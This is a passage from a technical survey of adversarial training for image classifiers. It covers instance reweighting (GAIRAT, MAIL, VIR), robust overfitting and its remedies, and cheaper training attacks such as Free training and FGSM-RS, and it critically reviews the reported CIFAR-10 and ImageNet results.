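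On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues report that MMA achieves higher robust accuracy on average over a range of budgets, and matches PGD-AT models whose budgets were carefully tuned. This makes MMA attractive when the right budget is unknown. It is less clearly suited to a benchmark at 8/255, because widening an image's margin from 10/255 to 14/255 does not improve the score.

MMA also trains on misclassified images without attacking them, which looks doubtful in light of the MART experiments.

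### GAIRAT: more weight for images near the boundary

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), by the lead author of FAT, runs the full attack on every image but gives the resulting losses different weights. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues observed that even large networks struggle to fit all the attacked training images within 100 epochs. As training proceeds, the network resists the attack on more and more images. They argue that continuing to give these images equal weight uses up the network's limited capacity and leaves too little for images near the decision boundary.

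They estimate an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to flip its label. With K steps in the attack, the weight is

w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1 and λ sets how generous the weighting is. GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. For the main CIFAR-10 results, λ was 0 and K was 10. In a batch of three images, this gives:

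| Image | κ | Weight before division | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0.9997 | 66.7% |
| Middling | 5 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Easy | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

The hard image counts about 22,000 times as much as the easy one. An image that withstands all ten steps also gets κ = 10, so once the model resists the attack on most of the training set, GAIRAT almost ignores those images. Other runs used λ = −1, which lowers the middle weight to 0.12. Because κ is not very informative while the model is still poor, training begins with a burn-in period of equal weights, which lasted 60 of the 120 epochs in the main runs.

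At the best checkpoint of a WRN-32-10, GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy was 57.81% under PGD-20 and 55.61% under PGD+, compared with 51.96% and 51.28% for PGD-AT. Its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than PGD-AT's. At the final checkpoint, it still led by seven points under PGD-20, which seemed to show that reweighting also reduced robust overfitting.

### How GAIRAT's advantage disappeared

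In an appendix to the GAIRAT paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues noted that the robustness of both GAIRAT and PGD-AT on ResNet-18 fell to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They attributed the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the model's logits by 10 before computing the attack's loss. This scaling doesn't change the model's predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest. It lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89% under PGD-20 and from 50.32% to 43.27% under PGD+. Against PGD-AT and FAT, the same scaling made the attack weaker.

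A likely reason is that GAIRAT leaves many images with logits that are close together. Once an image withstands the attack, its weight drops to almost nothing, and training no longer widens the gap between the true class and the wrong ones. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, one wrong class has 0.9, and eight others have 0. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient raises the wrong classes' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the class at 0.9 receives less than a quarter of the upward push and the other eight share the rest. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives that class 99.9% of the push, which directs the attack toward the nearest boundary.

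This would also explain why extra PGD steps barely helped, since every step follows the same poorly chosen loss. Hitaj and colleagues describe the effect as subtle gradient masking. They did not run AutoAttack, which is a stronger test than their scaled attack.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) tested GAIRAT on a WRN-34-10. GAIRAT scored 57.09% under PGD-100 but only 42.29% under AutoAttack, almost ten points below PGD-AT. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced GAIRAT to 51.97%, below its PGD-100 score, which is a sign of gradient masking that PGD-AT did not show.

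Their results are also evidence against the mismatch explanation. On ResNet-18, GAIRAT had 40.95% accuracy under an attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss, close to the figure in the GAIRAT paper's appendix, while PGD-AT had 51.75%. Both methods train on PGD examples, so the choice of training attack cannot explain the difference of about 11 points.

GAIRAT's original paper does report one respectable AutoAttack score, 59.64% with 500,000 extra images, about what Carmon and colleagues reached with the same data. But that model used a different loss, which shifted weight from an image's PGD example to a Carlini–Wagner example of the same image. Easy images therefore kept their full weight, so the result is weak evidence on whether ignoring them helps.

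### MAIL and VIR: smoother weights

GAIRAT's weight can take only eleven values with a ten-step attack, and κ depends on the route the attack happens to follow. MAIL, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, uses the model's probabilities on the attacked image instead:

margin = q_y − max over k ≠ y of q_k

w = sigmoid(−γ · (margin − b))

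The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, γ sets how sharply the weight falls, and b sets where it falls. Suppose γ = 10 and b = 0. An attacked image with probabilities of 0.4 for the true class and 0.5 for the most likely wrong class has a margin of −0.1 and a weight of 0.73. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the margin is 0.85 and the weight is 0.0002. MAIL removes the jumps between weights but can still give easy images almost no weight.

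Vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), which Fakorede and colleagues propose, adds a floor:

w = a · exp(−γ · p_y) · KL(p ‖ q) + b

The exponential is large when the model is unsure of the clean image, and the KL divergence is large when the attack changes the prediction a great deal. The constant b guarantees every image some weight. VIR can multiply the cross-entropy in PGD-AT or the KL penalty in TRADES. The WRN-34-10 results on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs, were:

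| Method | Clean | PGD-100 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.17% | 54.45% | 55.17% | 51.90% |
| GAIRAT | 85.24% | 57.09% | 44.96% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 84.83% | 58.86% | 51.26% | 47.10% |
| VIR with PGD-AT | 87.13% | 59.82% | 56.11% | 51.94% |
| TRADES | 85.20% | 54.81% | 56.02% | 53.09% |
| VIR with TRADES | 84.95% | 57.56% | 56.92% | 54.55% |

Adding VIR to PGD-AT raised accuracy by more than five points under PGD-100 but by only 0.04 points under AutoAttack, so the apparent gain in robustness came almost entirely from PGD failing to find adversarial examples. VIR did raise clean accuracy by a point, and it avoided the damage done by GAIRAT and MAIL.

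Tests on ResNet-18 support this reading. Raising the floor b from 0 to 0.1, which gives easy images more weight, lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 57.20% to 53.52% and so removed most of the gain under PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.32% to 48.17%, so the model did not become less robust.

VIR looks better with TRADES, where it gained 1.5 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 and 2.7 on ResNet-18, as well as 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet. But these comparisons also changed the overall strength of the KL penalty. VIR-TRADES multiplies a base weight of 5 by w, which is never below 1.6, so every image gets an effective β of at least 8. The plain TRADES baseline used 6 on WRN-34-10 and 4 on ResNet-18.

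VIR's weights may not vary much between images either. With the published settings, the two three-class images used to compare the earlier losses get w = 1.80 when the clean prediction is right and 1.69 when it is wrong, which gives effective β values of 9.0 and 8.5. Some of VIR's gain may therefore come from using a larger β for every image, which fits its 1.5-point loss of clean accuracy on ResNet-18. Comparing VIR with plain TRADES at β = 8 or 9 would help to separate the effect of a larger β from the effect of weighting images differently.

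Fakorede and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images. Adding VIR to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.03% to 64.31% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.33% to 89.73%. But this TRADES baseline is weak. The plain TRADES model in the IKL comparison, with the same network and number of images, beat VIR-TRADES by three points under AutoAttack. The 2023 runs lasted 400 epochs with batches of 512 images. It is unknown whether VIR would still help a better-trained model.

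### Uneven robustness between classes

Average robust accuracy can hide very poor results on some classes. Fakorede and colleagues cite an example in which an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. After adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD was about 17% for cats and 59% for ships. Cats resemble dogs, so their images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, and a smaller perturbation is enough to get them misclassified.

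Class-wise methods adjust training for whole classes to reduce this disparity. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, CFA, as customising the training configuration for each class to improve both robustness and fairness. The perturbation budget and β are natural settings to vary. For example, a smaller budget for cats would avoid training for a margin that is too large for that class. VIR has a similar effect without class-wise settings, since it gives cats the largest total weight.

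Class-wise methods need to be evaluated by class because average accuracy can hide their effect. On CIFAR-10, raising the robust accuracy of cats from 17% to 27% adds only one point to the average, and losing one point in each of the other classes would nearly cancel that gain. The worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack is a more useful measure, although it is noisier than the average because each class has only 1,000 test images.

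### When unequal treatment is worth using

With ResNet-18, GAIRAT and MAIL both scored below plain PGD-AT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These results don't support using either method, though Liu and colleagues still presented both in 2025 as ways to make better use of a model's capacity.

Early stopping with TRADES is worth trying when clean accuracy or training time matters more than the last half-point of robustness. Class-wise settings make sense when errors on a weak class are especially harmful. VIR-TRADES is reasonable to try after tuning β, provided the comparison includes plain TRADES with an equally strong average penalty.

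Any new weighting should keep a substantial minimum weight for easy images. Comparing PGD and AutoAttack scores before and after adding the weighting is also useful, because a sharply wider gap between them suggests that the weighting has mainly made the model harder for PGD to attack. On WRN-34-10, the gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack was 2.6 points for PGD-AT, 11.8 for MAIL and 14.8 for GAIRAT.

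## Stopping robustness from declining late in training

PGD-AT can become much less robust late in training, and this decline exaggerated FAT's advantage in the original tests. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop and fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

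Rice and colleagues called this decline robust overfitting. It is rare in ordinary training, where a network can fit every clean training image and still improve on the test set, so people usually train for as long as their compute allows. In adversarial training, this practice reduces robustness. From the best checkpoint to the end of the run, accuracy under PGD fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. When Rice and colleagues continued training a published robust model on ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

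Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping could match virtually all of the gains that newer algorithms had claimed. Much of TRADES's original lead over PGD-AT under PGD-20 came from using an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The best checkpoint of PGD-AT reached 57.7% under the same attack, a point above the published TRADES result.

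AutoAttack results support a weaker version of this conclusion. In ResNet-18 tests by Liu and colleagues, early stopping cut TRADES's lead over PGD-AT by about two thirds, from 5.4 points at the final checkpoint to 1.7 points at the best one.

### What it looks like in a training log

Liu and colleagues give these CIFAR-10 results for PGD-AT on ResNet-18, at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy and at the end of 120 epochs:

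| Measure | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.28% | 85.62% |
| PGD-20 | 50.29% | 45.86% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 49.31% | 43.25% |
| AutoAttack | 46.33% | 41.36% |

Training loss and clean accuracy both improved during this run while the model lost five points under AutoAttack. Detecting this decline requires also logging accuracy on attacked images outside the training set. With a stepped learning rate, that accuracy typically jumps right after the first learning-rate drop and then declines over many epochs. Catastrophic overfitting would instead appear as a sudden collapse.

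Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't solve the problem. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, and robustness changed more smoothly during training but showed the same decline. Its peak was also lower with each of these schedules than with the stepped one.

### Early stopping

Early stopping here means choosing an earlier version of the model. (FAT stops the attack early, which is unrelated.) The procedure is simple:

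1. Before training, set aside about 1,000 training images.
2. After each epoch, attack them with PGD-10 and record the accuracy.
3. Save the weights whenever this accuracy reaches a new high.
4. Use the last saved weights as the final model, and run AutoAttack on the test set once.

On CIFAR-10 the extra attacks add about 2% to the computation, since the held-out set is a fiftieth of the training data. Choosing a checkpoint this way works well in practice, although a score on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which seems too noisy for comparing neighbouring epochs. Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy with a held-out set, against 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint on the test set.

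They also tested whether standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. The figures are accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, with the best setting they found for each remedy:

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
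| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Without extra images, no remedy preserved robustness to the end of training as well as early stopping did, and combining one with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Extra images raised peak robustness by more than six points. Final robustness in that run was lower than the peak mostly because it varied widely from epoch to epoch, so training with extra images still requires checkpoint selection.

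### Weight averaging

Early stopping picks one set of weights from the run. Weight averaging combines many. After every update, training also updates a second copy of the weights:

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights

Training continues from the current weights, and the final model uses only the averaged copy. With τ = 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five CIFAR-10 epochs at 128 images per batch. This smooths out fluctuations between updates but is too short to undo a decline that lasts 90 epochs. One should therefore run the validation attack on the averaged model and still keep its best checkpoint.

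Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, report two versions of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, each averaged over three runs:

| Version | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 46.74% | 44.33% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.28% | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |

At face value, averaging adds 6.2 points under AutoAttack and increases training time by 1%. Both versions use the checkpoint that performed best on 1,000 held-out images, so this improvement is in addition to any gain from early stopping.

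However, the paper describes its set-up inconsistently. It lists PGD-AT with and without averaging as separate baselines, but also states that every method used weight averaging and label smoothing. If both baselines did, they would be the same method.

Judging by its memory use, the plain version seems to have kept no averaged copy of the weights. It used 0.09 GB less than the other version, and the difference was the same on Tiny ImageNet, where the images have four times as many pixels. A stored copy of the weights would explain this, because its size depends on the network and not on the images. It is unclear whether the plain version used label smoothing. If it trained on ordinary labels, the 6.2 points come from averaging and smoothing together.

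The gain from averaging may also depend on the schedule. Pan and Yao used a smooth schedule, which Rice and colleagues found lowers peak robustness, so averaging could have had more to recover. Other settings can matter as much. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a slightly different weight decay alone can reduce robust accuracy by more than seven points. Averaging is still worth using by default because it adds almost no overhead, but it is unlikely to raise robust accuracy by six points in every recipe.

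### Parameter interpolation

Parameter interpolation, which Liu and colleagues proposed in November 2025, feeds the average back into training. At the end of epoch n, it replaces the weights with

λ · (weights at the start of the epoch) + (1 − λ) · (weights at the end), where λ = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

and the next epoch starts from the result. In the first epoch λ is 0.18, so the model keeps most of what it has just learned. By epoch 120 it is 0.93, and the model keeps only 7% of the epoch's movement. The method thus slows training down gradually, where early stopping ends it at one point.

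The headline results combine interpolation with a new loss term, which compares clean and attacked logits after scaling both to unit length. With both changes, the ResNet-18 model lost only 0.8 points under AutoAttack between its best and final checkpoints, against 5.0 for PGD-AT. Tests of interpolation alone on a WRN-32-10 are more informative:

| Dataset and loss | PGD-20, without → with | AutoAttack, without → with |
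|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 48.77% → 52.80% | 47.78% → 48.35% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.14% → 58.93% | 50.38% → 53.73% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 28.13% → 34.46% | 23.99% → 29.47% |

For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, a four-point gain under PGD-20 shrank to 0.6 points under AutoAttack, and VIR's gain shrank similarly. The other two gains mostly held under AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues did not compare against plain weight averaging, so it is unknown whether feeding the average back into training improves on it. Until someone tests that, plain averaging is the simpler choice.

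### Label smoothing and ADR

A hard label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so cross-entropy always falls as the model becomes more confident in the true class. Label smoothing moves part of the probability to the other classes. With ten classes, Pan and Yao's smoothing factor of 0.4 gives the true class 0.64 and each other class 0.04 under the usual formula. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 16, or about 2.8, and a larger gap raises it.

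The change requires no extra computation. However, small gaps between logits can make PGD overestimate robustness, as they probably did with GAIRAT, so a gain from smoothing should be checked with AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's comparison, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy differed by 2.4 points for the plain version and 3.8 for the averaged one.

Uniform smoothing treats every wrong class alike, however similar it is to the true one. ADR (annealing self-distillation rectification), from Wu and colleagues in 2024, takes the soft label from the model itself:

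1. Keep a running average of the weights, as above, to serve as the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on the clean image and soften its probabilities with a temperature, a number that divides the logits.
3. Mix the result with the hard label. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, reduce the teacher's share by the amount of that preference.
4. Train on the attacked image with the mixed label. Over the run, lower the temperature and raise the teacher's normal share.

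Suppose the teacher assigns three classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, class 1 is correct, and the teacher's output normally has a weight of 0.8 in the label. A plain mixture with the true label would be (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), which still gives the wrong class the largest probability. The teacher's probability for that class is 0.3 higher than for the correct one, so ADR lowers the teacher's weight by 0.3, to 0.5, and the label becomes (0.65, 0.30, 0.05). This adjustment always gives the correct class the largest probability. ADR adds one forward pass per image, which is little computation compared with a ten-step attack.

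On CIFAR-10 without added images, Huang and colleagues report 86.11% clean accuracy and 55.26% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10 with ADR, compared with 84.62% and 55.27% for their baseline. This suggests that ADR improves clean accuracy but not robustness. However, the comparison is loose because they took such baselines from other papers or released models. The baseline is also stronger than any WRN-34-10 in the earlier tables, so it may already include some of the remedies in this section.

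### Adversarial weight perturbation

A model's loss can be low at its exact weights and much higher at weights close by. Researchers call such a solution a sharp minimum, and many suspect that it generalises poorly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains against sharpness by attacking the weights as well as the images:

min over θ of max over v of E [ max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

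with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and, for each layer l, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖θ_l‖

Here v is a change to the weights. The whole batch shares one v, while each image has its own δ. The limit is relative to the size of each layer because layers differ greatly in scale, and a typical γ is 0.005, or half a percent. One iteration has four steps:

1. Attack the images with PGD at the current weights θ.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and move the weights uphill to θ + v.
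3. Compute the loss and its gradient at θ + v.
4. Return to θ and apply that gradient there.

With a ten-step attack, an ordinary update takes eleven forward and backward passes and AWP takes twelve, about 9% more computation. With a one-step attack, AWP raises the number of passes from two to three, or 50%. AWP also needs memory to store v and a chosen value for γ. The method has no effect if γ is too small, and the network underfits if γ is too large. Wu and colleagues found that AWP raised peak robustness and sharply reduced the later decline.

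### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation for robust overfitting is that the training set is too small. The 50,000 images that are enough for ordinary training may not be enough for the harder adversarial task. If so, more images should prevent the decline, and Rice and colleagues saw no severe overfitting in the run with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. Huang and colleagues call training on generated images arguably the most effective remedy so far. But a shortage of data should also make larger networks worse, and when Rice and colleagues varied the width of a WideResNet, the best checkpoint kept improving with width. The gap between the best and final checkpoints was clear at every width. A shortage of data also doesn't explain what the network learns in the late epochs that makes it less robust.

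One possible cause of the decline is that the network memorises hard labels. An attack can push an image so close to another class that full confidence in the original label is no longer reasonable, and the network can reach that confidence only by memorising the image. If so, overfitting should worsen as the perturbation budget grows, and softer labels should reduce it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) found evidence for both. Overfitting was mild at a budget of 2/255 and grew as the budget rose to 8/255, and the robustness of a model trained on a teacher's soft labels changed little between its best and final checkpoints.

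If sharp minima cause the decline, any method that flattens the loss around the weights should reduce it, even with hard labels and no new data. AWP is the most direct test of this prediction, and it does reduce the decline under these conditions. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss around their interpolated model and found it flatter than around PGD-AT. This is weaker evidence, because the flatness could be a by-product of stopping the overfitting in some other way. The AWP result is also ambiguous, because AWP makes the training images harder to fit and so may also limit memorisation.

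### The loss of features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues give a more specific explanation of the decline. Some features belong to one class, while others, such as wheels, are shared by several. A wheel helps rule out cats and ships, but it also raises the logit for "truck" on an image of a car. Early in training, the network benefits from both kinds of feature. Once the loss is low, the remaining error comes partly from those raised logits, so training on hard labels suppresses the shared features even though they help on new images.

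To measure this, they multiply each feature in the network's last layer by its weight for a class, and average the results over attacked test images of that class. This gives a profile of the features that support each class. They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair of profiles and add up the positive values. The sum, class attribution similarity (CAS), covers 90 ordered pairs on CIFAR-10, so a CAS of 25.6 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.28. Their results for three training budgets were:

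| Budget | CAS: epoch 10, best, final | Robust accuracy: epoch 10, best, final |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7, 25.6, 9.0 | 36.9%, 47.8%, 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6, 18.9, 8.7 | 29.8%, 38.7%, 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4, 17.5, 8.4 | 23.8%, 31.3%, 28.1% |

CAS rose and fell with robustness at every budget. The same drop from best to final checkpoint appeared on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet and with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. CAS barely fell when training used a teacher's soft labels.

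Wei and colleagues also argue that their account explains why overfitting weakens above 8/255, where simple memorisation should make it worse. On their account, the network never learns many shared features at large budgets, so it has fewer to lose. The accuracy figures give this only limited support, because the decline shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2 but stays nearly constant as a share of peak accuracy, at 11%, 12% and 10%.

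Their theory uses a toy problem with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. A linear model gives weight w₁ to the class-specific features and w₂ to the shared ones. Under attack, the true class's average lead over the strongest wrong class works out as

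w₁ · (μ − 2ε) + w₂ · (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)

The term σ/√π appears because each shared feature separates the true class from only one of the two wrong classes, and the attack can target whichever wrong class is less well separated. Training therefore sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, while w₁ stays positive up to μ/2. Wei and colleagues prove that label smoothing raises the ε at which training stops using the shared features.

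They also prove that shared features help under attack, but this result compares the true class with only one wrong class at a time. When μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, training drops the shared features. Giving them the same weight as the others would raise the true class's chance of beating a particular wrong class from 66% to 71%, but lower its chance of beating both wrong classes, which a correct answer requires, from 66% to 57%. The toy problem explains why training would drop shared features, but not why dropping them would make the model less robust.

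The measurements on real networks have a similar limit, because CAS might fall because robustness was lost, rather than the reverse. In single-step training, CAS dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, when robust accuracy was near zero, which is consistent with either explanation. Training with soft labels can't show which is right, since soft labels would also reduce memorisation. A better test would keep the hard labels and add a penalty that holds CAS at its peak value. If robust accuracy still declined, the loss of shared features would be a symptom of robust overfitting and not its cause.

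## Cutting the cost of the attack used in training

Weight averaging and early stopping add only a percent or two to the computation adversarial training requires. Nearly all of the extra computation over ordinary training comes from the attack, so most attempts to reduce it change how the attack works.

### Counting passes

A forward pass runs the network on a batch of images, and a backward pass computes gradients of the loss. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per weight update, and every attack step adds another, so training with PGD-10 needs 11 pairs and training with a single-step attack needs two.

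These counts overstate the difference in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). In a weight update, the backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and also computes a gradient for every weight, and each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients. If the code skips them, an attack step takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and a weight update about as much as three. Training with PGD-10 then takes the equivalent of about 23 forward passes per update, which is 7.7 times the arithmetic of ordinary training instead of 11 times. Training with a single-step attack takes 1.7 times the arithmetic instead of twice.

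Measured time also includes loading images, moving data through memory and other overheads. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a WRN-34-10 with 1, 3, 5 and 10 PGD steps took 435, 785, 1,140 and 2,027 minutes. These times fit a straight line, with about 177 minutes for each attack step and 258 for everything else. Each step therefore took 69% as long as everything else, close to the two thirds expected from the FLOP count.

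Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 105 seconds per epoch for PGD-7 and 25 for a single-step attack, a ratio of 4.1. Counting passes gives a ratio of 4, and counting FLOPs gives 3.4. The measured ratio is closer to the first, so their code may have computed the weight gradients at every attack step.

Comparisons of total training time can mislead when the runs use different numbers of epochs. Zheng and colleagues list 55 minutes for ordinary training, which makes PGD-10 look 37 times slower. PGD-10 needs only eleven pairs of forward and backward passes for each pair in ordinary training, so the ordinary run presumably had far fewer epochs.

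### Free adversarial training

PGD-AT uses its attack passes only to change the pixels and its final pass only to change the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, get both gradients from the same backward pass:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the batch and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
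3. Update the weights.
4. Move δ by the full budget ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m updates. Then go to the next batch, keeping δ as the starting point.

To keep the total number of updates constant, the method divides the number of epochs by m.

On CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch, an epoch has 391 batches, so 80 ordinary epochs make 31,280 weight updates. Free training with m = 8 makes the same number of updates in ten epochs, because it updates the weights eight times on each batch. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD-7 needs eight such pairs per update, or 250,240 pairs for the same number of updates. With the compute that Free training uses, PGD-7 could run for ten epochs and make 3,910 updates.

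The recycled attack is cruder than PGD. Its gradient comes from weights that have changed by the time the perturbation is used, and the first update on each batch uses a perturbation made for different images. The steps are also so long that two negative gradients in a row move a pixel change from +8 to 0 and then to −8.

Repeating a batch also lowers clean accuracy, as these CIFAR-10 results for a WRN-32-10 show:

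| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, Free training matched the robustness of PGD-7 in a seventh of the time, with clean accuracy 1.3 points lower. But that PGD-7 model dated from 2017, and its long schedule left it open to robust overfitting. Wong and colleagues gave each method a short schedule and looked for the fewest epochs that reached 45% robust accuracy. PGD-7 needed ten epochs and Free training needed 80 epochs' worth of updates, but both took 17.4 minutes. In these two runs, which are the ones in the worked example, Free training made eight times as many weight updates with the same compute and saved no time.

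Free training is still used, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). In the 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao, free training took 28% as long as weight-averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was six points lower under AutoAttack (44.34%) and seven points lower on clean images (75.20%).

### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that Free training withstands PGD, where plain FGSM training fails, mainly because its perturbation doesn't start at zero. Their method, often called FGSM-RS, gets the same effect with random noise:

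1. Draw a starting change for each pixel value uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each pixel value by 1.25ε along its sign.
3. Clip the total change to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

With a budget of 8, the step is 10. A pixel change that starts at −5 and has a positive gradient ends at 5. One that starts at 3 would reach 13, so clipping brings it back to 8.

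Robust accuracy can depend heavily on the training attack's starting point and step size. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Robust accuracy was 0% with a start at zero, 44.01% with a random start and a step of 8, and 46.06% with a step of 10. It fell to 0% again with a step of 16, which pushes every pixel change to the edge of the budget. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, as Free training does, gave 42.37%.

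To check that the robustness was real, they also trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For these networks, an exact solver can prove that no allowed change to an image fools the model. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the solver verified 96.8% of images for the network trained with FGSM-RS and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

Two general techniques made the runs much shorter. A cyclic learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero, which lets training finish in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which is faster on graphics cards built for it. With both, FGSM-RS reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes. The original PGD-AT code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, 783 times as long. That factor breaks down as follows:

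| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs of PGD-7 instead of 205 | 20.5 |
| Mixed precision, a smaller network and different code | 13.9 |
| One attack step instead of seven | 4.1 |
| 15 epochs for FGSM-RS, where PGD-7 needed 10 | 0.67 |

The cheaper attack accounts for the last two rows, a factor of 2.8. The other 284 would be available to PGD-7 as well.

Wong and colleagues say FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training, but they compare it with the 2017 model's 45.80%. With the cyclic schedule and mixed precision, their own PGD-7 model reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while FGSM-RS reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. The tests by You and Lee described earlier showed a similar gap of five points under AutoAttack.

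On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12.1 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and Free training with m = 4 took 52.2 hours:

| Budget and method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50, ten restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| 2/255, Free | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| 4/255, FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| 4/255, Free | 60.42% | 31.08% |

This saving came from training for 15 epochs instead of 92, not from the attack. Without mixed precision, an FGSM-RS epoch averaged 58 minutes against 34 for Free training, even though FGSM-RS used smaller images for the first six epochs. Free training did worse on the short schedule, reaching at most 27.81% robust accuracy at 4/255 with about the same compute as FGSM-RS, although Wong and colleagues did not tune the schedule for Free training.

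### Reusing perturbations across epochs

PGD-AT discards each image's perturbation after the update and builds a new one in the next epoch. Zheng and colleagues found that the model changes so little between neighbouring epochs that the old perturbation keeps most of its strength. Their method, ATTA, stores the perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so the steps accumulate. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a new 12-step attack.

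Random cropping and flipping misalign the stored perturbation with the new version of the image. ATTA undoes the crop or flip before it stores the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 42.55% instead of 50.96%. ATTA also resets the perturbations every ten epochs, because those from early in training soon become useless.

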